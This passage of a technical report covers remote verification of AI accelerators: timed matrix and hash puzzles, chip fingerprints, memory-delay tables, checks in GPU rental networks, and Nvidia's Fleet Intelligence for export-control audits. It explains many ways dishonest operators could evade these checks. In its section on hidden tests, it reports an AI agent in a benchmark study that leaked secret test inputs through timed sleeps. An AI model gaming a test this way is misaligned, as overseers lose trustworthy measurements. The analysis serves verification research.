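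Lower precision was the most common trick in *SOL-ExecBench*, and a tight tolerance guards against it. Budanaz and colleagues let the tolerance grow with the square root of the number of terms in each sum, because independent rounding errors partly cancel. For 32-bit multiplication with 8,192 terms per sum, their rule sets a minimum tolerance of about one part in 93,000 of the largest entry. Rounding the inputs to 16 bits would usually cause errors several times larger than that, so the check would detect it.

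But an operator can meet even a tight tolerance without using the intended arithmetic, by splitting each 32-bit number into two less precise parts and combining three fast multiplications into a nearly exact result. An A100's tensor cores could in principle deliver 52 trillion FLOP/s this way, slightly more than the H100 PCIe's rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This is another reason to test the tensor cores directly, in the chip's fastest formats.

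Finally, an operator can do what Huawei's phones did and give the chip full power only while the verifier tests it. If Tee and Happel's 2.9-second test runs once a day, the accelerator could run at half its power limit for the other 99.997 per cent of the time, and the answer would not reveal it. The operator could also pause an undeclared job, answer the challenge and resume. A verifier counting a state's capacity may not mind, since the chip can do the work, but a customer who pays for that capacity has been cheated.

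### Hidden tests, surprise and audits

UL's private app exposed Huawei because UL ran it on phones in its own laboratory. A remote verifier has to send the test to the operator, who can keep a copy and study it, so the test may stay secret only until its first use. Information can also leak through the results. In a study by Budanaz and colleagues, one AI agent wrote a program that slept for a time calculated from the hidden inputs, so that the reported speed would reveal them. The agent gained nothing because the final test drew its inputs from a second secret seed. A verifier should also avoid telling an operator how close each reply came to the time limit, since this would help the operator tune a substitute.

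Changing the test periodically also helps, but the Nvidia case suggests that the effect of a single change is short-lived. SPEC rarely replaces its suites. It had used the 2017 programs for years when it marked Intel's results, and jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) shows testers using the successor by May 2026. A verifier could change its test far more often by using the nonce to set the matrix sizes, the number formats and the order of arithmetic and memory steps. It would then need to measure genuine chips to set a time limit for every combination.

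Unannounced checks help detect absent chips but do much less against special-casing, because software can recognise a challenge and switch modes within milliseconds. An operator who knows that checks come on the first of the month can use the accelerator elsewhere and bring it back in time. If the checks come at random and allow only seconds for a reply, the operator cannot return it in time, so a chip that is away a tenth of the time would have about a 4 per cent chance of escaping 30 challenges.

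Benchmark developers also inspect code. Budanaz and colleagues flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection, partly by searching for suspicious commands, such as ones that read a timer. Unlike them, a remote verifier cannot be sure that the inspected code is the code that will run.

Futuremark's method of comparing two versions of a test is easier to use remotely. The verifier could send a familiar challenge and an altered one that requires the same amount of work. A machine that does all the work in both should take about the same time for each, but one that special-cases the familiar version would be slower on the altered one. This can expose special-casing even if the verifier doesn't know how it works. The comparison would not expose a shortcut that works equally well on both versions.

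The verifier can also attack its own test before using it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one AI agent to exploit a benchmark and another to repair it. It evaluates this approach on KernelBench with 15 publicly reported tricks, 11 of which targeted the timing or the correctness check. This kind of testing would probably find simple software tricks before a hostile operator did, though an operator with more computing power than the verifier could search for longer.

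### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders uncovered much of the cheating described here. Members of Futuremark's testing programme and two technology websites noticed the faults in 3DMark03, AnandTech reported on Huawei's phones, and independent analysts questioned Sakana's results. Futuremark argued that cheating in its benchmark might be no harder than cheating in a game, but that its openness gave outsiders the tools to expose it. Scrutiny also improves the tests. After METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, excluded 43 KernelBench tasks for poor quality, Stanford's researchers repaired or replaced many of the flawed ones.

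A secret test would lose that help, and its mistakes would be harder to find. Users were able to trace the fault in Linpack's matrix generator because the code was public. An operator who fails a secret test cannot repeat it to show that the test was wrong. Operators may also refuse to run unknown code alongside valuable models, and a state would have reason to suspect that a rival's secret test was collecting information.

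Most of the test can be public if the nonce is long and no shortcut gives the answer with much less computation. The verifier can publish the program, the tolerance and the method for setting time limits, and keep the nonce secret until the challenge begins. GPU tests designed for untrusted operators use fresh random values for this reason. After each round, the verifier can release the nonce and the reply so that anyone with a genuine chip can repeat the computation. The verifier can also publish a digest of the planned test times in advance and the times themselves afterwards, to show that it did not change them to single out one operator.

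## GPU tests designed for an untrusted operator

Some researchers have designed GPU tests assuming that the operator will cheat, and worked out in advance what a dishonest operator could do in the time allowed. None of these tests meets all six requirements, but each addresses a problem that DCGM, burn-in and MLPerf do not.

### A program that checks itself

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the oldest of these tests, a program for Nvidia's A100. The program is meant to let users run code on a GPU whose operating system might be hostile and know that nobody has altered the code.

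The verifier sends the GPU a program and a set of random challenges, one for each streaming multiprocessor (SM). The program reads its own instructions at pseudo-random positions and combines them into a number called a checksum, which changes if the program is altered. An operator could keep an unaltered copy elsewhere in memory and redirect the reads to it, but this would add instructions to every pass and slow the program down. The verifier therefore accepts a checksum only if it is correct and arrives within a time limit.

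This works only if the honest program leaves the chip no idle time that a cheat could use. Ivanov and colleagues occupied every SM and every register, and gave the chip arithmetic to do during the 250 to 500 clock cycles it spends waiting for memory. Nvidia's compiler produced code that was far too slow, so they worked out the A100's undocumented instruction format and wrote the critical part in machine code.

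| Version | Average time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Time to check on an AMD server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Basic, with one added instruction | 0.498 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 10.0 s |
| With self-modifying code and an inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

For the basic version, Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, the average plus 2.5 standard deviations. About 0.5 per cent of honest runs exceed it and have to start again. They then simulated an attack by adding one do-nothing instruction to the 428-instruction loop. The minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

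Those two figures differ by 0.2 milliseconds, in which a signal could travel only 20 km and back. Ordinary variation in internet delay would hide that difference, so SAGE puts the verifier on the same machine as the GPU, inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the host processor that the operating system is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

The version of SAGE with the tight margin also lacks one of its defences, which stops an operator from running an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy. With this defence, the program uses the current checksum to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The A100 can't fetch the rewritten instructions fast enough, so its speed drops to 75 per cent of peak, which leaves a quarter of the chip's time idle for a cheat to use. Adding an inner loop fills the idle time but makes the checksum far slower to verify.

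The published version by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) covers fewer attackers than the preprint. It defends against remote attackers who alter software, and it assumes that the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware and knows the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed. But a verifier of AI chips is trying to establish those facts. An H100 passed off as an A100 could finish early, leaving spare time for cheating. The timings also come from one test machine, and healthy chips of the same model can differ by several per cent, far more than the 0.7 per cent slowdown caused by an added instruction.

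SAGE is now mainly of historical interest, because each later GPU generation would need new machine code and, as Ivanov and colleagues noted in 2022, Intel was phasing out SGX. One part of the design could still help with remote location checks. The GPU and the verifier use the checksum as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. Only a device that has done the timed work should know the checksum when the reply arrives, so later messages under that key should come from the same device. A verifier could use such a key to link a long workload to a short reply for measuring distance, as long as the operator cannot copy the key out of the GPU.

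### Puzzles for different parts of the chip

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU. The verifier sends puzzles over a network and checks whether the replies are correct and how quickly they arrive. The puzzles are meant to detect whether a GPU is busy with other work, not whether it is genuine, but they could provide the workload for either test.

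In the hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash (a digest that nobody can predict without computing it) falls below a target. The hash function, Argon2id, requires a set amount of memory for each attempt, which was 1 MB per thread in these tests. The verifier can check a solution by computing one hash, though the GPU may have needed thousands of attempts to find it. On a T4, a small Nvidia data-centre card from 2018, the solving times followed an exponential distribution, as expected in theory, so the GPU may find a solution almost immediately or search for several times the average.

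One solving time therefore says very little about a chip's speed. Monfared and colleagues propose adding up n solving times and accepting the chip if the total S satisfies

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / 2λ + n·t₀

Here λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, t₀ is the delay from the network and processing, and α is the share of chips running exactly at that minimum speed that the verifier is willing to reject. The χ² term comes from a standard statistical table. For 20 puzzles and α = 5 per cent, the test allows an average time 1.39 times what the minimum speed implies. Ignoring network delay, a chip running at half the required speed would pass about 7 per cent of the time, and one only 10 per cent too slow would pass about 87 per cent of the time. Reliably catching a chip that is 10 per cent too slow would take about a thousand puzzles.

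The sequential puzzle has much steadier times. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The only known shortcut requires the prime factors of N, which the operator does not have. The GPU also returns a short proof, which the verifier can check much faster than it could repeat the squarings. Monfared and colleagues ran 256 chains at once to fill the T4, but the puzzle uses the ordinary arithmetic units and leaves the tensor cores idle.

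The GEMM puzzle loads the tensor cores. The GPU hashes a seed repeatedly, generates two matrices from each new hash, multiplies them, and hashes the product. A product succeeds when its hash falls below a target. On an H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows, so each multiplication requires 70 trillion operations, which take at least 71 milliseconds at the rated speed of the full-power H100. If one product in 1,024 succeeds, the search takes at least 73 seconds on average.

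To check the winning product, the verifier uses the random-vector method with a vector of zeros and ones, and repeats it five times. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five rounds. But the verifier needs the whole product for this check, which is 4.3 GB at four bytes per number. This puzzle also reintroduces luck, so a verifier who only wants to measure speed would do better with the fixed chain of multiplications proposed for DCGM.

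Rounding affects this check too. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) reports that exact recomputation fails because different GPUs do not give identical results. Monfared and colleagues suggest either allowing a small tolerance or using modular arithmetic, in which whole numbers wrap around at a large prime and every answer is exact. Modular arithmetic would probably shift work away from the 16-bit floating-point formats that the verifier wants to test.

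Filling the matrices with random whole numbers between −256 and 256 should avoid that trade-off. The 16-bit formats hold these numbers exactly. With 8,192 terms per sum, the totals would practically never exceed 16.8 million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number up to that size exactly. Chips that add the terms in different orders should then return identical bits, so the verifier could compare digests directly. The numbers are also slightly too large for 8-bit arithmetic, so a cheaper chip could not simply switch to that faster format.

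Monfared and colleagues found that the GPU solved all three puzzles more slowly when it was also running a language model. On the T4, the hash puzzle took longer alongside a model that occupied 9 GB of memory than alongside one that occupied 2 GB. Competition for the ordinary arithmetic units slowed the sequential puzzle, and competition for the tensor cores slowed the GEMM puzzle. These slowdowns make the puzzles useful for detecting hidden work, but they also make it harder to identify the chip, since a busy H100 and an idle slower chip may take equally long. A verifier who wants to know which chip is present would have to require that it be idle, as DCGM does.

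### Data that must stay in fast memory

The puzzles don't test most of the chip's memory. Monfared and colleagues' fourth test checks whether a large block of data is still in the GPU's HBM.

1. The verifier has the GPU store a block of random data that cannot be compressed.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends fresh nonces.
3. The GPU computes hashes that depend on the nonces and on scattered parts of the block, then combines them into one digest.
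4. The verifier checks the digest and the time.

If the operator has moved the block to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over the PCIe link, which is much slower than HBM. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in HBM, and the two sets of times did not overlap across 550 measurements. When a 72-billion-parameter language model ran on the same GPU, part of the block spilled into host memory and the reply slowed visibly.

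A test like this could expose cards with too little memory, which DCGM's default memory test does not do. It would exclude an RTX 5090, which could not hold the block, but not an 80 GB A100, which has enough memory and whose bandwidth is too close to the H100 PCIe's for the test to tell them apart.

The 350-millisecond delay assumes that the entire block is in the wrong place. If the delay grows in proportion to the missing data, an operator who moved a tenth of the block would add only about 35 milliseconds, which a long network route could hide. The operator could also keep the block in a neighbouring GPU. The full-power H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so it could deliver 60 GB in about 133 milliseconds, compared with about 940 milliseconds over PCIe. Monfared and colleagues mention NVLink but tested only host memory.

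The verifier also needs to know the block's contents to check the digest. If every GPU holds a different random block, the verifier needs 600 TB of records for 10,000 GPUs. If they all hold the same block, one GPU might answer for several others unless the verifier challenges them all at once.

Monfared and colleagues compared the overhead of the four tests while a language model ran for ten minutes. The three puzzles ran continuously, increased power use and took up memory. The hash and sequential puzzles also noticeably reduced the number of tokens the model produced per second. The memory test, which ran at random intervals, had a "negligible" effect on power and speed.

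That result requires the operator to reserve 60 GB of an 80 GB card for data that has no other use. The slowdown is negligible only for a model that fits in the remaining 20 GB. A job that uses the full memory of every chip would need four times as many chips. The GPU could release the memory between checks, but then the test would no longer show what the operator did in the meantime.

Monfared and colleagues show that the timing distributions differ in each of the four tests, but they set no pass thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs that the GPU did the work.

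### Fingerprints in place of keys

Another chip of the same model could answer any of these puzzles correctly and quickly. The usual way to identify an individual chip is by its key. Nvidia's attestation key derives from a secret fused into the GPU, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. Tee and Happel worry that a skilled operator with physical access could extract it.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences. In their program, one thread in each SM reads a shared counter and adds one to it, so the values show the order in which the threads reached the counter. This order depends partly on the physical chip. The program repeats the process for many rounds, and a seed determines which thread in each SM takes part in each round and how long it waits before starting. The sequence of the threads' places in the order forms the fingerprint.

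Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for a large set of secret seeds. In each later check, the verifier would send the chip one unused seed and compare the reply with the recorded fingerprint. Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding values.

They tested 24 H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as later checks. The nearest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8 per cent of single runs (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). Using the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100). In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

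These figures do not yet show that the method would work for a large cluster. If a single run failed 1.2 per cent of the time, a check of 10,000 genuine chips would produce about 120 failures. Even for paired runs, the data do not rule out a failure rate of 1.5 per cent. Accepting the better of two runs also gives a decoy two chances to pass. The experiment matched fingerprints to the nearest of 24 known GPUs, whereas a verifier must also reject chips that it has never seen. To do that, it needs to set a maximum distance for a match, but fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differ a lot.

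Tee and Happel did not establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. They also raise the harder problem that an operator might run the program many times on the real chip and build a model that predicts its replies to new seeds. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and holding some back, so that an operator who has defeated the known ones still risks meeting a new one.

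Storing the replies themselves would be much harder than for matrix multiplication, because the operator could not split the work across thousands of GPUs. Every fingerprint has to come from the chip being tested, which would need about 395 years to run all the 32-bit seeds at 2.9 seconds each. The operator would do better to steal the verifier's list of future seeds, so the list would need strong protection.

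Recording enough fingerprints during burn-in looks feasible. A daily check with a new seed each time would use 1,825 seeds over five years. Recording eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, would take just under 12 hours per chip, and all the chips could do it simultaneously. Recording enough for hourly checks would take 24 times as long.

A matching fingerprint is not evidence that the chip can do useful work. The race runs a single thread per SM and hardly uses the tensor cores or the HBM, so an H200 with faulty memory might still match.

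### Maps of memory delay

Alpay and Alpay tried to identify GPUs physically by the time each SM takes to reach memory. They worked as customers who rent GPUs and have no access to serial numbers or Nvidia's attestation. Their program tabulates the delay from every SM to a set of memory locations. They call the summary of these measurements, with its digests and the network evidence, a topology certificate. They used it to check identity, hardware class and location on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200.

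The table of delays was stable. During six hours at full load, the RTX 5090's delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and each of the 358 tables recorded had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. Alpay and Alpay then matched the delay pattern of each SM on the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 to its nearest neighbour among the rest. Every SM matched one from the same GPU.

The 100 per cent accuracy in that comparison is weak evidence that the method can identify individual GPUs, because the two GPUs are different products. The RTX 5090 has 170 SMs and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so counting SMs would tell them apart. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they did not distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and cite earlier research for the claim that this can be done.

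Their test of hardware class is more persuasive. The program bypasses the caches and reads 64 locations spread across the HBM, which reveals how the chip's memory system is divided.

| GPU | Groups of SMs found | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | None | None |
| H200 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

On the B200, the groups correspond to the two dies in the package. An SM took about 278 cycles to reach memory on its own die and 308 to reach memory on the other. Recording a full table takes about 2.5 seconds, so a provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 should be easy to catch. The table probably would not distinguish the H100 from the H200, which have nearly the same processor.

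Monfared and colleagues propose another way to identify a GPU's model, using rounding errors. GPUs of different designs add numbers in different orders, so a fixed series of calculations produces a characteristic pattern of tiny errors. Their program turns this pattern into a digest and uses it to scramble the block in the memory test. But because the calculations and their input are fixed, an operator could run them once on a genuine H100 and give the digest to every decoy. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not securely bind the result to the hardware.

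The delay table has the same weakness. A table that barely changes in six hours makes a good fingerprint, but it is also easy to copy. Alpay and Alpay's certificate contains digests of the program, the settings and the measurements, which show only that nobody altered the measurements after the certificate was made. The certificate formula contains no nonce, so the certificate does not prove that the GPU took the measurements that day. An operator could save a genuine table, add a little random variation and send it again.

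Alpay and Alpay argue that their method defeats relays, in which a machine near the landmark answers for a chip that is abroad, because the nearby machine has a different delay table. This argument fails if the nearby machine sends a saved copy of the chip's table. Tee and Happel include seeds in their fingerprints to prevent this kind of replay. A verifier using delay tables could similarly choose the memory locations after the test begins, but an operator who had mapped the whole memory might still predict the answers.

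The certificate's location estimate depended on where the measuring points were. For the V100, 167 probes gave a region within 270 km of the declared site, compared with 44 km for the B200. In an earlier measurement of a machine in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the delays alone could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay conclude that the certificate suits cooperative hosts, and that vendor attestation is stronger where the hardware supports it.

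### Checks in GPU rental networks

Some rental networks already test GPUs whose owners they have no reason to trust. These networks pay people, often in cryptocurrency, to connect their own machines, so an owner can make money with a convincing fake.

io.net, a network built on the Solana blockchain, had to deal with fakes in 2024. Users expected a free distribution of its new token and tried to increase their share by registering GPUs that did not exist. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the reported methods. Some people sold virtualised GPUs, and others used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on the network's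 public status page. The company spent several days separating real devices from false ones, and Shadid warned that the supply of GPUs might fall for a time while partners reconnected.

io.net's documentation now describes an hourly check. In *What is Proof-of-Work?*, the company explains that each device has to find a number that fits a pattern, such as a hash with a certain number of leading zeros. The system also verifies that the device has the amount of memory it reported, because GPUs with different amounts can be equally fast at hashing.

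The check can load an honest supplier's device for up to 15 minutes in every hour. A device may fail because it is busy with another job or has an outdated driver. Even a correctly configured device can time out by chance, as expected from the exponentially distributed solving times in Monfared and colleagues' experiments, and io.net advises its owner to repeat the setup. A marketplace can tolerate such mistakes because a supplier who fails loses some income until the next successful check, but a treaty verifier would have to treat a random timeout more seriously.

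Chutes, a network that runs AI models on machines owned by anonymous suppliers, uses a check closer to AI work. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) calls the component graval-priv, part of what users know as GraVal, and its method "Proof of Consecutive VRAM Work" (VRAM is the GPU's memory). According to Chutes' security documentation, the GPU performs a series of matrix multiplications and returns diagonal slices of the matrices. The time this takes and the pattern of memory access are supposed to show the GPU's speed and memory size.

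Returning only the diagonal greatly reduces the data sent back, but it would be unsafe for a single multiplication, because an operator could compute just the 8,192 diagonal entries of an 8,192-row product. That takes about 134 million operations instead of 1.1 trillion. In a chain of multiplications, where each product feeds the next, this shortcut saves only about one multiplication. Running the multiplications consecutively, as the method's name specifies, therefore matters to its security.

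GraVal works on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs because it uses OpenCL, a general programming system, and clBLAS, an older mathematics library. Such general code probably does not use the tensor cores, so an operator with specially tuned code might make a cheaper card look faster. Chutes keeps the component's source code secret, so outsiders can't easily test whether this would work.

Chutes also uses GraVal to create an encryption key from the GPU's identifier and a random challenge, and says that this ties the connection to the physical hardware. The strength of that tie depends on details that Chutes has not published. Ordinary software on the machine can read the identifier, so it is not secret. If the key depended only on the identifier and the challenge, a machine with both could compute the key without having the GPU.

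Chutes adds hardware attestation from Intel and Nvidia for its most sensitive work. It argues that protected hardware can also have flaws and that software checks limit the damage. It also sends random challenges while a machine is in service, such as a request for the digest of a random part of a model file, and removes any supplier who fails to respond.

### What a diagnostic suite could borrow

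Several of these ideas need only modest changes to a suite such as DCGM, but others require a program that operators would have no other reason to run.

| Ingredient | Source | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chained multiplications from a fresh seed | Chutes; Monfared and colleagues | Existing GEMM tests |
| Random-vector or digest check of products | Monfared and colleagues | The verifier's computer, if the suite returns the results |
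| Timed hash of a block that fills the memory | Monfared and colleagues | Existing memory tests |
| Table of memory delays | Alpay and Alpay | A short extra module |
| Seeded fingerprint of an individual chip | Tee and Happel | A new program with enrolment records |
| Checksum of the test's own code | Ivanov and colleagues | A new program for each GPU generation |

The memory test is probably the most useful addition. DCGM already fills most of the memory and reads it back, so a modified version could fill it with data generated from a nonce, hash the data in a random order and return the digest. Releasing the memory after the test would avoid the permanent loss of 60 GB. The data would have to be slow to generate, with each part depending on earlier parts. Otherwise, a card with too little memory could regenerate the missing parts during the hash.

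A delay table would also be easy to add because the program is short and runs in seconds. It might help honest operators notice an unusual chip. On its own, it would be useful against careless substitution but not against an operator who sends a saved table.

The fingerprint and the self-checking program are harder to add. Tee and Happel developed the fingerprint by trial and error because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about how its chips work. They expect that establishing its security would take repeated rounds of attack and repair. SAGE, the self-checking program, needed machine code tuned to one GPU. Nvidia could develop both more easily than outsiders because it knows the hardware.

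Combining all these elements in one suite would still not show that the identified chip did the heavy computation. An operator could produce the fingerprint on a damaged H200 and run the multiplications on a healthy one beside it. Making each stage depend on the previous stage's result would not prevent this, because the two chips could exchange a 32-byte digest in microseconds. Challenging all the declared chips at once would help, since every healthy declared chip would be busy with its own challenge, but an undeclared spare could still do the damaged chip's work. A stronger approach might be to record the fingerprint while the same SMs multiply matrices, so that the work affects the fingerprint. Tee and Happel did not test their fingerprints under such a load.

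## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and signed health reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects health data from customers' accelerators, along with signed evidence of what those accelerators are. Nvidia built the service to help operators keep their own machines running. It now wants some operators to use it to show the US government that their chips have not been smuggled.

### From optional service to export-control tool

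Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an opt-in program that customers would install themselves. They would see the power use, temperature and errors of all their GPUs on one dashboard, and they could customise the data. Nvidia also said in the announcement that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Chinese authorities had questioned the security of the company's chips earlier that year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

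The service became generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. By the end of November, Nvidia had also begun to pressure cloud companies in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a report that these companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

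On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia describes the service as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

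Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new measures to matter most to partners with business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The timing was probably deliberate, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify on export controls before the Senate Banking Committee three days later (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At the hearing he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

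Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000. He said the usual route is for a shell company to buy the chips legally in a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. A company like that would never install Fleet Intelligence. To catch it, somebody has to compare the list of chips sold with the list of chips sending health reports, then investigate the missing ones.

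### How the data reach Nvidia

Nvidia's launch post describes a program on the operator's server that sends out two streams of data. The first carries health readings (steps 2 and 3 below) and the second carries signed evidence (steps 4 to 7).

1. The operator installs the program, called the agent, on each GPU server and enrols the server with the service.
2. The agent gathers readings through DCGM and through GPUd, an open-source monitoring program. Nvidia's *data collection rationale* divides the data into facts about the machine, which the agent collects once or when they change, and measurements that it takes repeatedly. According to the agent's readme file (Nvidia, 2026), these include power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and the driver's error codes.
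3. The agent sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which looks for faults and shows the results on the operator's dashboard.
4. Once a day, or on demand, the agent asks each supported GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia has certified.
5. The agent forwards this evidence over a secure channel to a second Nvidia service, which handles attestation.
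6. The attestation service compares the measurements with reference integrity manifests. These are lists of expected values that Nvidia generates whenever it builds a version of the GPU's start-up firmware.
7. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator sees the result on the dashboard and can download it in a report.

An auditor should take the result directly from Nvidia's server. The launch post mentions no signature on the downloaded report, so an operator could presumably edit the file before handing it over.

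### What the GPU signs and what the host reports

Only the evidence in steps 4 to 7 carries the GPU's signature. The operator's computer supplies everything else.

| Information | Who produces it | Signed by the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration measurements | GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation | DCGM and GPUd on the host | No |
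| Memory faults and driver errors | DCGM and GPUd on the host | No |
| Results of periodic health checks | DCGM and GPUd on the host | No |
| Driver version, network and disk use | Host | No |
| Grouping of servers by site | Operator, at enrolment | No |

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what data leaves their servers, but a dishonest operator can also use it to compile a version that sends invented temperatures and clock speeds. The operator could also leave the agent unchanged and falsify the data it receives from DCGM, which runs under the operator's control. These weaknesses did not matter while customers used the dashboard only to monitor their own machines.

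The signed evidence passes through the same agent, but any change by the operator would invalidate the signature. The launch post does not mention a nonce, which would stop the operator from resending old evidence, but nonces are so common that Nvidia probably uses one.

The larger gap is that Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the newest) but supports attestation only on the last two. A health report for an H100 or H200, both Hopper chips, therefore relies entirely on what the host sends. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips, since H100s can sign evidence when they run in a protected mode called confidential computing, and trials of location checks have used them. Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs outside that mode, and Nvidia supports this kind of attestation only from Blackwell onwards.

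Smugglers still want Hopper chips, even though they are no longer the fastest. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen sold H100s openly. For Fleet Intelligence to help with chips that have already gone missing, Nvidia will need to either extend attestation to Hopper or rely more on site visits.

### How the service finds a location

The launch post describes how operators can group servers by site but does not explain how Nvidia would confirm where a site is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and communication delays to determine location.

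If the host's software answers the timed message, the delay tells Nvidia where the host is, but not necessarily where the GPU is. An operator could then have an ordinary server in Malaysia answer quickly and fetch the day's signed evidence from a GPU in China. Fetching it would add a few dozen milliseconds, which would not matter in a check that runs once a day with no stated time limit. The GPU itself has to sign the timed reply to rule this out, as it does in the landmark method.

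Voltgrid News, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, reports that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but would not always be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

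### Does any of this show that the chip works at full speed?

A pass on the signed part is evidence that the report was signed with a key belonging to a genuine Nvidia GPU and that the firmware was what Nvidia expected. It doesn't show that the GPU works properly, because a GPU with dead tensor cores could still pass every day.

The unsigned part comes closer, because a chip that really drew 1,000 W at a high clock speed all day would almost certainly be doing heavy computation. But the verifier has to trust the operator for these readings, and some of them are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Nvidia's usual utilisation figure is the share of time in which any program was running on the GPU, so a program that keeps only one SM busy can push it to 100 per cent.

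A verifier could compare the readings with a measurement the operator does not control, such as the electricity company's meter. Ten thousand GPUs that report 1,000 W each should draw 10 MW in total. If a tenth of them do not exist, the meter should show 1 MW less. The comparison is rough because cooling and other equipment also use power, and an operator could make up the difference with undeclared chips or heaters. Still, the check would make large-scale false reporting more expensive.

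The periodic health checks come from DCGM and GPUd. The launch post does not list the checks, but they are unlikely to include DCGM's heavier tests, which require exclusive use of the GPU. Nvidia also promises that the agent is read-only and changes nothing on the host.

A timed workload would supply what both streams lack. Fleet Intelligence already has much of what this requires: an agent on each server, a daily schedule, a connection to Nvidia and a record of which keys belong to which chips. Nvidia's service could send each GPU the chain of a thousand matrix multiplications proposed for DCGM and time the reply. Nvidia rates the B200 at roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so it would need at least half a second to complete the chain. A full-power H100 would need at least 1.1 seconds. Nvidia would have to drop its promise that the agent is read-only, and operators would have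 to clear the GPU of other work first.

The service could then use the digest of the result as the nonce for the next attestation. The signature would show that the GPU with the right key signed after the work was finished, but not that this GPU did the work.

Nvidia is better placed than anyone else to close that gap because it writes the firmware that attestation measures. Nvidia could put the challenge into firmware that signs only results it has computed itself. The existing comparison with reference values would then confirm that the GPU was running this firmware. An operator who had extracted the key could forge that confirmation too, but the key would not speed up the matrix multiplication, so the operator would still need access to a real accelerator of about the right speed. A decoy would therefore cost nearly as much as the chip it replaced.

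### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

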